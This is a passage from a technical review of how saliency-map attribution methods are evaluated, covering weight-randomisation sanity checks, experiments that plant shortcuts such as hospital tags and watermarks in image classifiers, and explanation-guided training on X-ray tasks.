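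Adebayo and colleagues responded to the criticism in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by reporting correlations with and without signs. Sundararajan and Taly are right that the numerical values integrated gradients produces respond to the model's weights. But a map drawn in shades of a single colour shows only absolute values, and a reader can still see the bird in it. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and that researchers need to work on how to draw them. They also say that they haven't shown the methods to be trustworthy, only that the experiment didn't show them to be untrustworthy.

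### Whether the choice of task decides the verdict

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects to the images used in these experiments. An MNIST picture contains nothing but a digit, so even an untrained network may respond to the digit. Highlighting the digit is also correct for a trained network, so the two networks' maps can agree even when the attribution method works properly. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often have a single object in the middle.

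They propose to average the effect of training over different tasks. Let $E(x; M_t)$ be the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $E(x; M')$ the map for an untrained network. The effect is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\, P(t \mid x)$$

where $P(t \mid x)$ is the probability of the task given the image. The original test considers only the ordinary task of naming the digit, for which the difference is close to zero with guided backpropagation.

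Yona and Greenfeld therefore invented tasks in which the trained network has to use other parts of the image. They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell the cut digits from the whole ones. For whole digits, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and untrained networks. They also added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit. Each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to identify. Finally, they placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one of two groups. For this pair, the untrained network's map covered both pictures, but the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

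The gradient and guided backpropagation both passed these tests, so Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in the tests to prefer the gradient. Their evidence is example maps rather than measurements, but it agrees with the theory. Under that theory, the trained filters and upper layers can still make one region of a guided backpropagation map brighter than another.

This shows that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the model altogether, but it doesn't much help a developer who wants to use saliency maps to confirm that her model was trained correctly. A method can pass the new standard if training changes its maps on some task, however contrived, whereas she has to interpret the maps for her own task. If each of her photographs shows one dog in the middle, the maps of trained and untrained networks look alike.

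### Why a good map should survive some scrambling

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test ranks explanation methods differently from a common test of faithfulness. For the faithfulness test, they replaced the 30 regions of each photograph that a method highlighted most with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. The score fell further with guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation than with the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranked these methods in roughly the reverse order.

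Part of the explanation lies in how SSIM works. For two small patches $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a factor $m$, which compares their average values, by a fraction that depends on how they vary together:

$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = m(A, B) \times \frac{c + 2\,\text{cov}(A, B)}{c + \text{var}(A) + \text{var}(B)}$$

Here $c$ is a small constant. If one of the patches is random noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the fraction. An attribution method that returned random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps regardless of faithfulness.

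The rest of the explanation concerns the scrambling itself. When a researcher scrambles only the upper layers, the lower ones go on working as trained. The network is then

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

where $\phi$ stands for the intact lower layers and $g$ for the random upper ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, $f$ can't respond to it either, whatever $g$ does. A faithful map has to leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling, and this alone makes the two maps similar.

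Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose that random weights, equally likely to be positive or negative, combine two groups of signals, and that every signal in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}\right)$$

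where $n$ is the number of signals in each group. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. Whatever part of the photograph excites the lower layers will probably still dominate the output of the scrambled network.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34, which has these connections, the new class scores were strongly correlated with the original ones. The map barely changed, as it should if the network still does nearly the same thing.

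They accept that a map should respond to the weights, but conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether the map responds at all, not to rank methods by how much it changes. This is a strong argument against treating small differences in SSIM as differences in quality. It is a weaker defence of maps that stay the same when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers are left to explain the similarity.

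### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two repairs. Its "smooth" test averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, so that a noisy method no longer benefits from its noise. The test also scrambles the network from the bottom up. Gradient maps did noticeably worse than before, while guided backpropagation's result hardly changed.

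Their "efficient" test drops the comparison of two maps. It sorts the pixel values of a map into bins and calculates the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$, $e$ is the original map, and $\hat{e}$ is the map after the researchers randomized all the network's weights. A network with random weights should give a more disordered map, so a higher $q$ is better. By this measure, guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and SmoothGrad, contrary to the 2018 finding. No method was consistently best, and in some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below random maps.

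The efficient test also has a weakness, because the entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are. If scrambling moved a bright patch from the dog to the sky without changing its values, $q$ would be zero even though the explanation was completely different. Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests are under small and large disturbances. On a scale up to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, depending on the setting, and the efficient one scored modestly higher, between 0.55 and 0.74.

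The maps from all ten methods in their study changed at least somewhat when the network was randomized, so all ten pass the yes-or-no version of the test, the only version that Binder and colleagues consider valid. Because every common method passes it, this version can't help a developer choose between them.

### Tests on vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have applied the cascading test to vision transformers, which instead cut an image into patches and repeatedly mix information between all of them. The results depend on the method and the measure.

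The clearest pass comes from *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains a transformer's decision through parts of the object. Re-initialising only the stored patterns that represent the classes reduced accuracy on bird species from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation between old and new explanations from 1 to 0. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), the maps of the standard transformer ViT-B/16 also changed as the scrambling progressed, but the researchers judged this by eye.

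Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, built a transformer whose output is a sum of contributions from single patches, so it produces its own saliency maps. After scrambling, the maps' correlation with the originals fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They took this low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports a similar figure, a rank correlation of 0.454, for a version of relevance propagation on a fully scrambled ViT-B/16, and counts it as a failure. The test has no agreed threshold, so researchers can interpret similar correlations as a pass or a failure.

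*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the calculations behind the maps. Relevance propagation sends importance back from the output along many paths through the network, and the researchers measured how much the distribution over these paths changed. It changed almost completely as soon as they scrambled the first layer, while the maps kept some of their structure. The calculation therefore contained information about the damage, but this information was lost when the method added up the paths to produce a map.

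*qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives an even clearer example of two measures producing conflicting results. After complete scrambling, the transformer's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which alone would suggest that the map failed the test, but the most important tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would produce. The maps are smooth and have no negative values, so their cosine similarity is high even when their peaks are in different places.

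### Why a method can pass and still miss a shortcut

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls both randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary because a map that never changes with the model can't reveal anything about it. To see why they aren't sufficient, suppose a method draws the outline of the dog for any network that recognises dogs well on the test images, and random dots for any other network. It would pass both tests, but it would also outline the dog for a network that relies on the lawn behind the dog, as long as the test images have the same lawn.

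Scrambling a network's weights destroys everything it has learned. A network that relies on a shortcut, such as the lawn in a photo, may have nearly the same edge and texture filters as a sound one and differ only in how it combines them. A map can therefore change when the network is scrambled but not change in response to this smaller difference. Binder and colleagues also point out that a randomly scrambled network is unlike any model a developer would want to release, so it is unclear what the test shows about realistic models.

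The tests are also easier than the developer's task, because the experimenter can compare the broken network's map with one from a sound network. A developer with only one network would have to recognise a map as wrong without knowing what the right one looks like.

A poor result in the weight test doesn't prove that a method will miss shortcuts, either. Guided backpropagation, the best-known method to fail that test, highlighted a planted background in the 2020 paper about as well as the gradient did. A method can lose much of the information in the upper layers and still show a shortcut that the lower layers detect, so researchers have to test directly whether it reveals shortcuts.

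## Experiments that plant a shortcut and check whether the map finds it

The direct way to test whether maps reveal shortcuts is to plant one. Researchers add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class and train a network. They then confirm that the network relies on the cue, for instance by adding it to new images and counting how many predictions change. Without this check, they can't tell whether a map that leaves the tag dark has missed a shortcut, because the network may have learned to recognise the objects instead. Finally, they compute the maps and measure how strongly they highlight the cue. They should do the same for a network that doesn't rely on it, because if the tag is equally bright for both networks, a developer can't use the map to tell which one she has.

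### Birds in the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest

An early success for saliency maps comes from the 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues that also tested wrong labels and overwritten weights. They placed every bird in the training set in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these pictures classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

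The researchers used 15 attribution methods to compute maps for 190 images and compared the maps with two ideal ones. The first ideal map had a bright background and a dark animal. Maps from 13 of the methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with it, while random noise scored almost zero against the methods' maps. The second ideal map was the first weighted by the method's own map of the background without the animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against it, and the researchers concluded that the maps identify the planted background.

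The second comparison is partly circular, since it mostly tests whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal in front of it. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored highest on the second comparison (0.98) but only 0.075 on the first. But the first comparison may be too strict, because a network can recognise a bamboo forest without using every stalk.

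Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it could classify the background alone, the animal alone, or both together with high accuracy. A faithful map might then highlight the animal too, which would wrongly count as an error when compared with the ideal map. This is a good objection to the scores but not to the main finding, because the network could use the background and the maps highlighted it. A larger gap is that the scores come only from a network that relied on the background, so they don't show whether the bamboo would have been just as bright in the maps of a network that ignored it.

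### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared networks that relied on a cue with networks that didn't. They used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis on knee X-rays, and identifying ten breeds of dog. The cues were a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In each case, only one class had the cue. For example, the researchers put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

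To measure how much a network relied on a cue, they took images without the cue that the network had assigned to some other class, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the class that had the cue in training. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class and $j$ is the class with the cue, this spurious score is

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moves 180 of 200 such X-rays to the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. These cutoffs make the comparison clear, but they leave out networks with scores in between, such as 0.4, which would be quite dangerous in a hospital.

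They then compared maps by SSIM in three ways:

- The measure for known shortcuts compares the flawed network's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that shows only the cue.
- The measure for unknown shortcuts compares the flawed and normal networks' maps of the same clean image. A high value means that the flawed network's maps look normal.
- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that contains the cue. In a variant, the researchers compared the normal network's map with the ideal map. High values are bad in both versions, because the normal network doesn't use the cue.

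The paper calls an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The next table shows how closely the maps of tagged images resembled the ideal map. The first number in each cell is for the flawed network and the second for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
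| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps show the tag nearly as well for normal networks as for networks that rely on it. Guided backpropagation, which did worst in the randomisation tests, shows the tag best when the network relies on it. For dogs, the normal network's gradient maps resembled the ideal map slightly more than the flawed network's did. A developer who sees a bright tag on a picture of a dog therefore learns very little about her network. Integrated gradients separated the two networks best on the hand X-rays, with a difference of 0.21.

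Some of this similarity may come from how the researchers measured it. The ideal map is black everywhere except at the tag, and two black patches have an SSIM of 1. A map that is dark over most of the image can therefore score fairly well without highlighting the tag. This weakens the evidence for false alarms and for successful detection equally.

The two networks' maps of the same image had the following similarities, given as the range over the three tasks.

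| Method | Clean images, tag | Clean images, blur | Images with tag | Images with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32–0.42 | 0.23–0.38 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.36–0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.33–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.47–0.64 | 0.38–0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35–0.39 | 0.24–0.35 | 0.45–0.68 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.64–0.75 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.51–0.73 |

The blur was much harder to detect than the tag. Even on blurred images, the flawed networks' maps had an SSIM of only 0.13 to 0.35 with the ideal map, whichever method the researchers used. This may be because a blurred area has few edges for the methods to highlight. The result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the appendix gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper doesn't define the label it uses for those values. For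 the stripes, the paper reports results similar to those for the tag but doesn't include an equivalent table.

### Does "unknown" mean "undetectable"?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude, mainly from the clean images, that the maps don't reveal a shortcut the developer is unaware of. But for three of the four methods, the flawed and normal networks' maps of those images were only weakly similar by the paper's own scale. The exception was guided backpropagation, which made the flawed network look normal.

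That doesn't make the other three methods useful to a developer, who has no normal network to compare with. The maps may also differ for reasons unrelated to the tag. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights might have maps that differ just as much, and the paper's tables don't include this comparison. The scores on clean images are therefore weak evidence either way.

The paper also argues that false alarms are the more likely outcome, because the two networks' maps were usually more alike on images with the cue than on clean ones. This comparison isn't very informative, because a tag makes the maps more similar by adding the same sharp edges to both, and low similarity on clean images would, if anything, count in a method's favour. The resemblance between the normal networks' maps and the ideal map is better evidence of false alarms.

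A developer who doesn't know about a tag can still come across it. If her held-out images come from the same hospital as her training images, every pre-puberty X-ray has the tag, and she only needs to look at a few maps of that class. The researchers who found the copyright tag on the horse pictures hadn't suspected it either. The paper's measure for unknown shortcuts is for the case where she sees only images without the cue. This could happen if she tests the network on another hospital's data, but then she would probably see accuracy fall and suspect a problem anyway.

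The paper therefore advises developers who want to confirm that a network relies on a visible cue to compute maps of images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue indicates. It reports that two other kinds of explanation, and the people who used them, also had trouble with cues that nobody had pointed out.

### Watermarks that predict the class and watermarks that don't

Clark and colleagues focused on false alarms. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each class had the watermark, so it didn't help distinguish dogs from cats. In the third, no picture had it. They split each version into training and test images in five ways and trained five small convolutional networks on each split.

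To measure how much a map highlights the watermark, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average importance of all pixels. With $a_i$ for the absolute attribution of pixel $i$, $W$ for the pixels in the watermark and $D$ for the number of pixels in the image, the measure is

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

A value of 2 means the watermark's pixels are twice as important as the average pixel. The table shows the networks' AUCs and the values for integrated gradients, averaged over cats and dogs.

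| Watermark in training | AUC, same kind of images | AUC, watermark on half of each class | RIW with watermark | RIW without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| On half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| On no picture | 0.90 | 0.87 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks used the watermark as a shortcut. But the maps highlighted it almost as strongly for the second group, even though the watermark did not indicate a dog in that group's training data. They highlighted it most strongly for networks trained without any watermarked images.

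Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in highlighting each factor explained. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67%, depending on the attribution method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. When they included the networks that had never seen a watermark, training explained 8% to 31%. This increase doesn't help anyone find shortcuts, because it comes from the networks that had never seen a watermark. Putting the watermark in a different place on each image gave similar results.

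### Brightness, edges and inverted colours

A watermark can stand out because it is bright or because it has sharp edges. To separate these causes, Clark and colleagues inverted the stored pixel values without changing the pictures, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. Networks trained on the inverted values performed as before, with an AUC of 0.92 that fell to 0.78 when the watermark was no longer informative.

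The maps changed nonetheless. In maps from Gradient SHAP (a relative of expected gradients) and one version of relevance propagation, the watermarked area was now less important than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients did the same for both groups of networks trained with watermarks. Deconvolution (a method similar to guided backpropagation) and the other version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark. The first three methods seem to respond mainly to the size of the stored numbers, and the other two mainly to edges.

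Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP produce maps that depend on how image files store brightness, partly because their baseline is an image of zeros, which is black before the inversion and white afterwards. This does not mean their arithmetic is wrong, but a developer who accepts the software's default settings would still get such a map.

In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the brightness of whole pictures, darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. The resulting networks' AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness was no longer informative. For four of the five methods, the importance of the lightness channel depended mostly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned. Deconvolution worked as a developer would want, though the effect was small. It gave more importance to lightness in both darkened and brightened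 pictures, but only for the networks that used brightness as a shortcut.

### How far the watermark result goes

The planted shortcut was fairly weak. Guessing "dog" whenever the watermark was present would give an AUC of 0.80, while a network trained without watermarks reached 0.90 from the animals alone. The first group of networks could therefore still predict better by using the animals, and a faithful map would give the watermark only part of the importance. By contrast, the networks that the 2022 paper counted as flawed switched more than 85% of their predictions when the cue appeared. Clark and colleagues didn't report how often the watermark changed individual predictions, so their averages may combine images where it decided the prediction with images where it hardly mattered.

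The study's measure also ignores the sign of each attribution. Suppose a watermark has two pixels, and one network gives both an attribution of +3 for "dog", while another gives them +3 and −3. The average absolute value is 3 in both cases, but the signed values add up to 6 for the first network and 0 for the second. The first network treats the watermark as evidence of a dog, while the second may only be subtracting it from the picture. Signed maps might therefore distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor better than the study suggests. But many developers look at unsigned maps, in which the two watermarks would look the same.

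Neither point explains why the watermark was brightest for the networks that had never seen it. These networks were somewhat less accurate on watermarked pictures, so the watermark did affect them, but they couldn't have learned it as a shortcut. In the kind of maps the study tested, a highlighted watermark is only a reason to investigate. The study covered only one small type of network, used the attribution methods with their default settings, and didn't include the gradient, Grad-CAM or LIME.

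### Leaving the network no alternative

Zhou and colleagues made sure that a network relied on the planted cue. They chose pairs of bird species that networks easily confuse and replaced each photograph's label with the result of a coin flip. Then they manipulated only the photographs with a positive new label, by adding a watermark or noise or by changing the blur, brightness or hue of one region. Because the new labels did not depend on the birds, a network could do better than chance only by using the manipulation.

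They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them classified more than 95% of the 200 test images correctly. The probability of reaching 95% by guessing is below $10^{-43}$. For these networks, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the manipulated region. This also holds for photographs without the manipulation, because the network recognises them by its absence.

None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to this. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. The networks depended more on the manipulation as they became more accurate during training, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks clearly reflected this. SHAP also highlighted larger watermarks more, but Zhou and colleagues point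 out that developers most need help with cues that are hard to see.

A standard of nearly 100% is stricter than a developer needs, because she looks for the brightest part of a map rather than adding up its pixels. SHAP's average corresponds to about 3.3 times as much attribution per pixel inside the region as outside it, which she might well notice. But the results vary widely between manipulations, and she wouldn't know in advance which kind she was looking for.

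In a further experiment, the researchers kept the original label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so that the birds became partly informative again. They then used the Shapley value to work out how much credit the manipulation should get. A perfect network is right half the time with no information, always with the manipulation, and at most a share $r$ of the time with only the rest of the image. Revealing the manipulation first therefore adds 0.5 to the accuracy, and revealing it second adds at least $1 - r$. The average of the two, divided by the total gain of 0.5, gives

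$$\text{share of the manipulation} \geq \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 + 1 - r)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

If 80% of the labels stay the same, the manipulation should get at least 70% of the credit. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell as $r$ rose, as expected, and the gradient stayed within the permitted range on images that had the watermark. No method followed the pattern for the other manipulations. This calculation divides up the network's accuracy over many images, while SHAP divides up the output for one image, so the two need not agree exactly.

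Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test an explanation method before using it on their actual network. They would train another network that must use a known cue, then check whether the method highlights that cue. This would let them measure how often the method misses that kind of cue on their own data. To measure how often it raises false alarms, they would also need a network that ignores the cue.

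### Planted artefacts in chest X-rays

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. The study trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images containing one of three artefacts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting strip that covered part of the lower image. The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion. The AUC rose with the proportion and reached almost 1 at 100%, so a developer choosing by score alone would have picked the most contaminated network.

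The researchers counted how many of the artefact's pixels were in the 10% of the image that the map highlighted most. They also measured how much the map changed when they added or removed the artefact. SHAP did best among the five methods applied to a standard network. It found the tag extremely well but had trouble with the lines, because it scores patches of pixels and a thin line covers only a small part of each patch. Attri-Net, a network that makes its predictions from maps it generates itself, had the most balanced results, and only its maps showed the lines in a way people could understand. Guided backpropagation gave the artefacts similar scores whether or not they had been in the training data.

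Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding such shortcuts. Their test was easier than a developer's task in one respect, because they scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the artefact. A developer who could pick out these images would already know about the shortcut. This selection also makes false alarms harder to measure. The researchers applied it even to the networks trained without artefacts, and a map is right to highlight the artefact on any image where it changed the prediction.

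### Finding the shortcut where it is absent

In the best result for Grad-CAM, the maps pointed to a shortcut even on images that didn't contain it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook largely written by the AI model Claude Sonnet 5, describes a small network that distinguishes cats from cars on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. Every training picture of a car had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner. The network's accuracy was 98.0% on a test set with the square and 63.0% on one without it. A normal network's accuracy hardly depended on the square.

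| Network | Test set | Gradient peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | With square | 0% | 0% |
| With shortcut | With square | 96% | 100% |
| With shortcut | Without square | 56% | 92% |

This shows that clean images can reveal a shortcut. The network treated an empty corner as evidence of a cat, so a faithful map should highlight that corner. There were no false alarms for the normal network, even on the test set with the conspicuous white square.

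Several differences may explain why Clark and colleagues found so many false alarms and this test found none. The square predicted the class perfectly, while their watermark predicted it correctly only 80% of the time. The textbook also records only the highest point of each map, and a watermark can be twice as bright as the average pixel without containing the highest point. A reader who looks at the whole map could still notice the watermark and become suspicious.

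Blank maps may have inflated Grad-CAM's 92%. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so a map can be blank if nothing in the image supports the class. Common software then returns the first cell as the maximum, which is in the top left corner, where the square was. The textbook doesn't say how many maps were blank. Repeating the test with the square in another corner would show whether they affected the result. The gradient method probably doesn't have this problem, but at 56%, many of its maps would still point a developer to the wrong place.

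### Combining many maps

Clark and colleagues found that informative watermarks looked slightly brighter than uninformative ones on the maps from every attribution method. The difference was too small to see on a single map, but it was statistically clear over 1,440 test images. Combining many maps might reveal a shortcut that can't be seen on one. The clustering method that found the padding strips on aeroplane pictures combines maps without anyone having to suspect a shortcut first, but a person still has to look at the clusters and recognise the problem.

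*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for locating shortcuts that people can't see. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, and may use it as a shortcut if most of the sick patients in the training data are men. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under examination, one trained on the same task with data in which sex and disease were unrelated, and one trained to predict the patient's sex.

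For each network, the method computes maps of all the test images, divides them into regions, and ranks the regions of each image by importance. The median rank of each region over all images gives one ranking per network. The examined network and the sex network may rank regions similarly just because both look at the chest, so the method first removes whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict. If $e_{\text{test}}$ and $e_{\text{sex}}$ are the remainders, the result is their correlation:

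$$\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{test}}, e_{\text{sex}})$$

A high value means the examined network differs from the balanced one in the same regions that help to predict sex. Multiplying the two standardised remainders for each region gives a new map of where the shortcut probably lies.

The researchers tested this on hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the photographs and X-rays, they trained the examined networks on 10,000 images, only 50 of which went against the planted association. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. When they increased the share of images that went against the association from 10% to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the photographs.

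Achara and colleagues also tried to detect the shortcut by predicting gender from the networks' internal features. This didn't work, because they could predict gender about as well from a balanced network (an AUC of 0.972 for one type of network) as from the most biased one (0.982). A network can thus contain information about gender without relying on it much. The correlation between maps was better at distinguishing balanced from biased networks.

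The published significance tests may overstate the strength of the results because they shuffle the regions as if each were independent. The study mostly used Grad-CAM, which produces a map of only 7 by 7 cells for one of the main networks. The software enlarges this map, and the method then divides it into more regions than there were cells, so neighbouring regions partly repeat each other. Ranking the regions also requires images that line up, such as those of faces or chests, so the method doesn't suit collections like holiday photographs.

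OSCAR doesn't need anyone to mark where the shortcut is, but it needs training images labeled with the suspected attribute and enough varied data to train the balanced network. A developer can therefore use it to check a suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex, but not one she hasn't thought of, such as the hospital's scanner. With the same labels, she could also measure accuracy separately for sick and healthy men and women. The researchers did this first and found that the examined networks performed worse than the balanced ones in their weakest group. The combined maps also indicate which part of the image to investigate.

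## Experiments that correct the map and check whether the model improves

If a good map meant a good model, a developer could cure a flawed network by training it to produce good maps. Researchers call this explanation-guided training. Somebody draws a mask around the part of each training image that the network should use, and the training algorithm penalises the network when its map highlights anything outside the mask. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reasoned that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, their loss was

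$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{i}\left(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_{c}\log p_c(x_n)\right)^{2}$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $A_{ni}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ of image $n$ lies outside the mask and 0 if inside. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In an invented example, a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for the lungs and $x_2$ for a hospital tag. In the training data, both are 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones. Any two weights that add up to 1 give the right output for every training image, so the ordinary loss is the same for the weights (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0). A penalty of $\lambda w_2^2$ on the tag's gradient favors the second model, because it adds $0.64\lambda$ to the first model's loss and nothing to the second's. At a hospital that tags healthy patients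 instead, a sick patient has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. The first model outputs −0.6, which is wrong, and the second outputs 1, which is right.

Ross and colleagues got the same effect in small networks. They added a grey square to a corner of each MNIST digit. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images and was random in the test images. Test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary MNIST, and penalising the gradient in the squares restored it to the ordinary level. They also trained a second network without a mask marking the squares, instead penalising its gradients wherever the first network's had been largest. It reached the ordinary accuracy too, though an expert would still have to decide which of the two networks was right for good reasons.

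### From crosses to X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started out believing that maps reveal whether a network will fail on new data. They therefore expected better maps and better performance to go together, and trained a standard network, ResNet-18, in several ways that use masks. Two of these penalise the gradient outside the mask: the method by Ross and colleagues and a variant called GradMask. The other three leave the map alone:

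- ActDiff compares the network's internal features for the whole image with those for a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled, and penalises the difference.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell from these features whether the image was shuffled, while the classifier learns to prevent this.
- The simplest method trains only on the shuffled copies.

To score a map, the researchers kept as many of its brightest pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the area shared by these pixels $B$ and the mask $M$ by the area that the two cover together:

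$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B \cup M|}$$

In the first task, the network had to distinguish pictures with one cross from pictures with two. In the training images, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also revealed the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. The ordinary network learned to use the box and got an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked the two classes in the wrong order every time. All the other methods reduced reliance on the box, although the two gradient penalties made training unstable. Networks with better maps generally had higher AUCs. One exception was the network trained on shuffled copies, which performed well even though its maps still highlighted the box.

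The researchers then used real X-rays in two tasks. In the site task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart. In the training set, 90% of the sick patients came from the Spanish collection PadChest and 10% from an American one, and in the test set these proportions were reversed. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the view task, the network had to recognise pneumonia. In training, 90% of the positive images were taken from one direction, and in testing, 90% were taken from the other. Here the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease. The table shows averages over ten training runs, with the overlap calculated from integrated gradients.

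| Training method | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Penalty by Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

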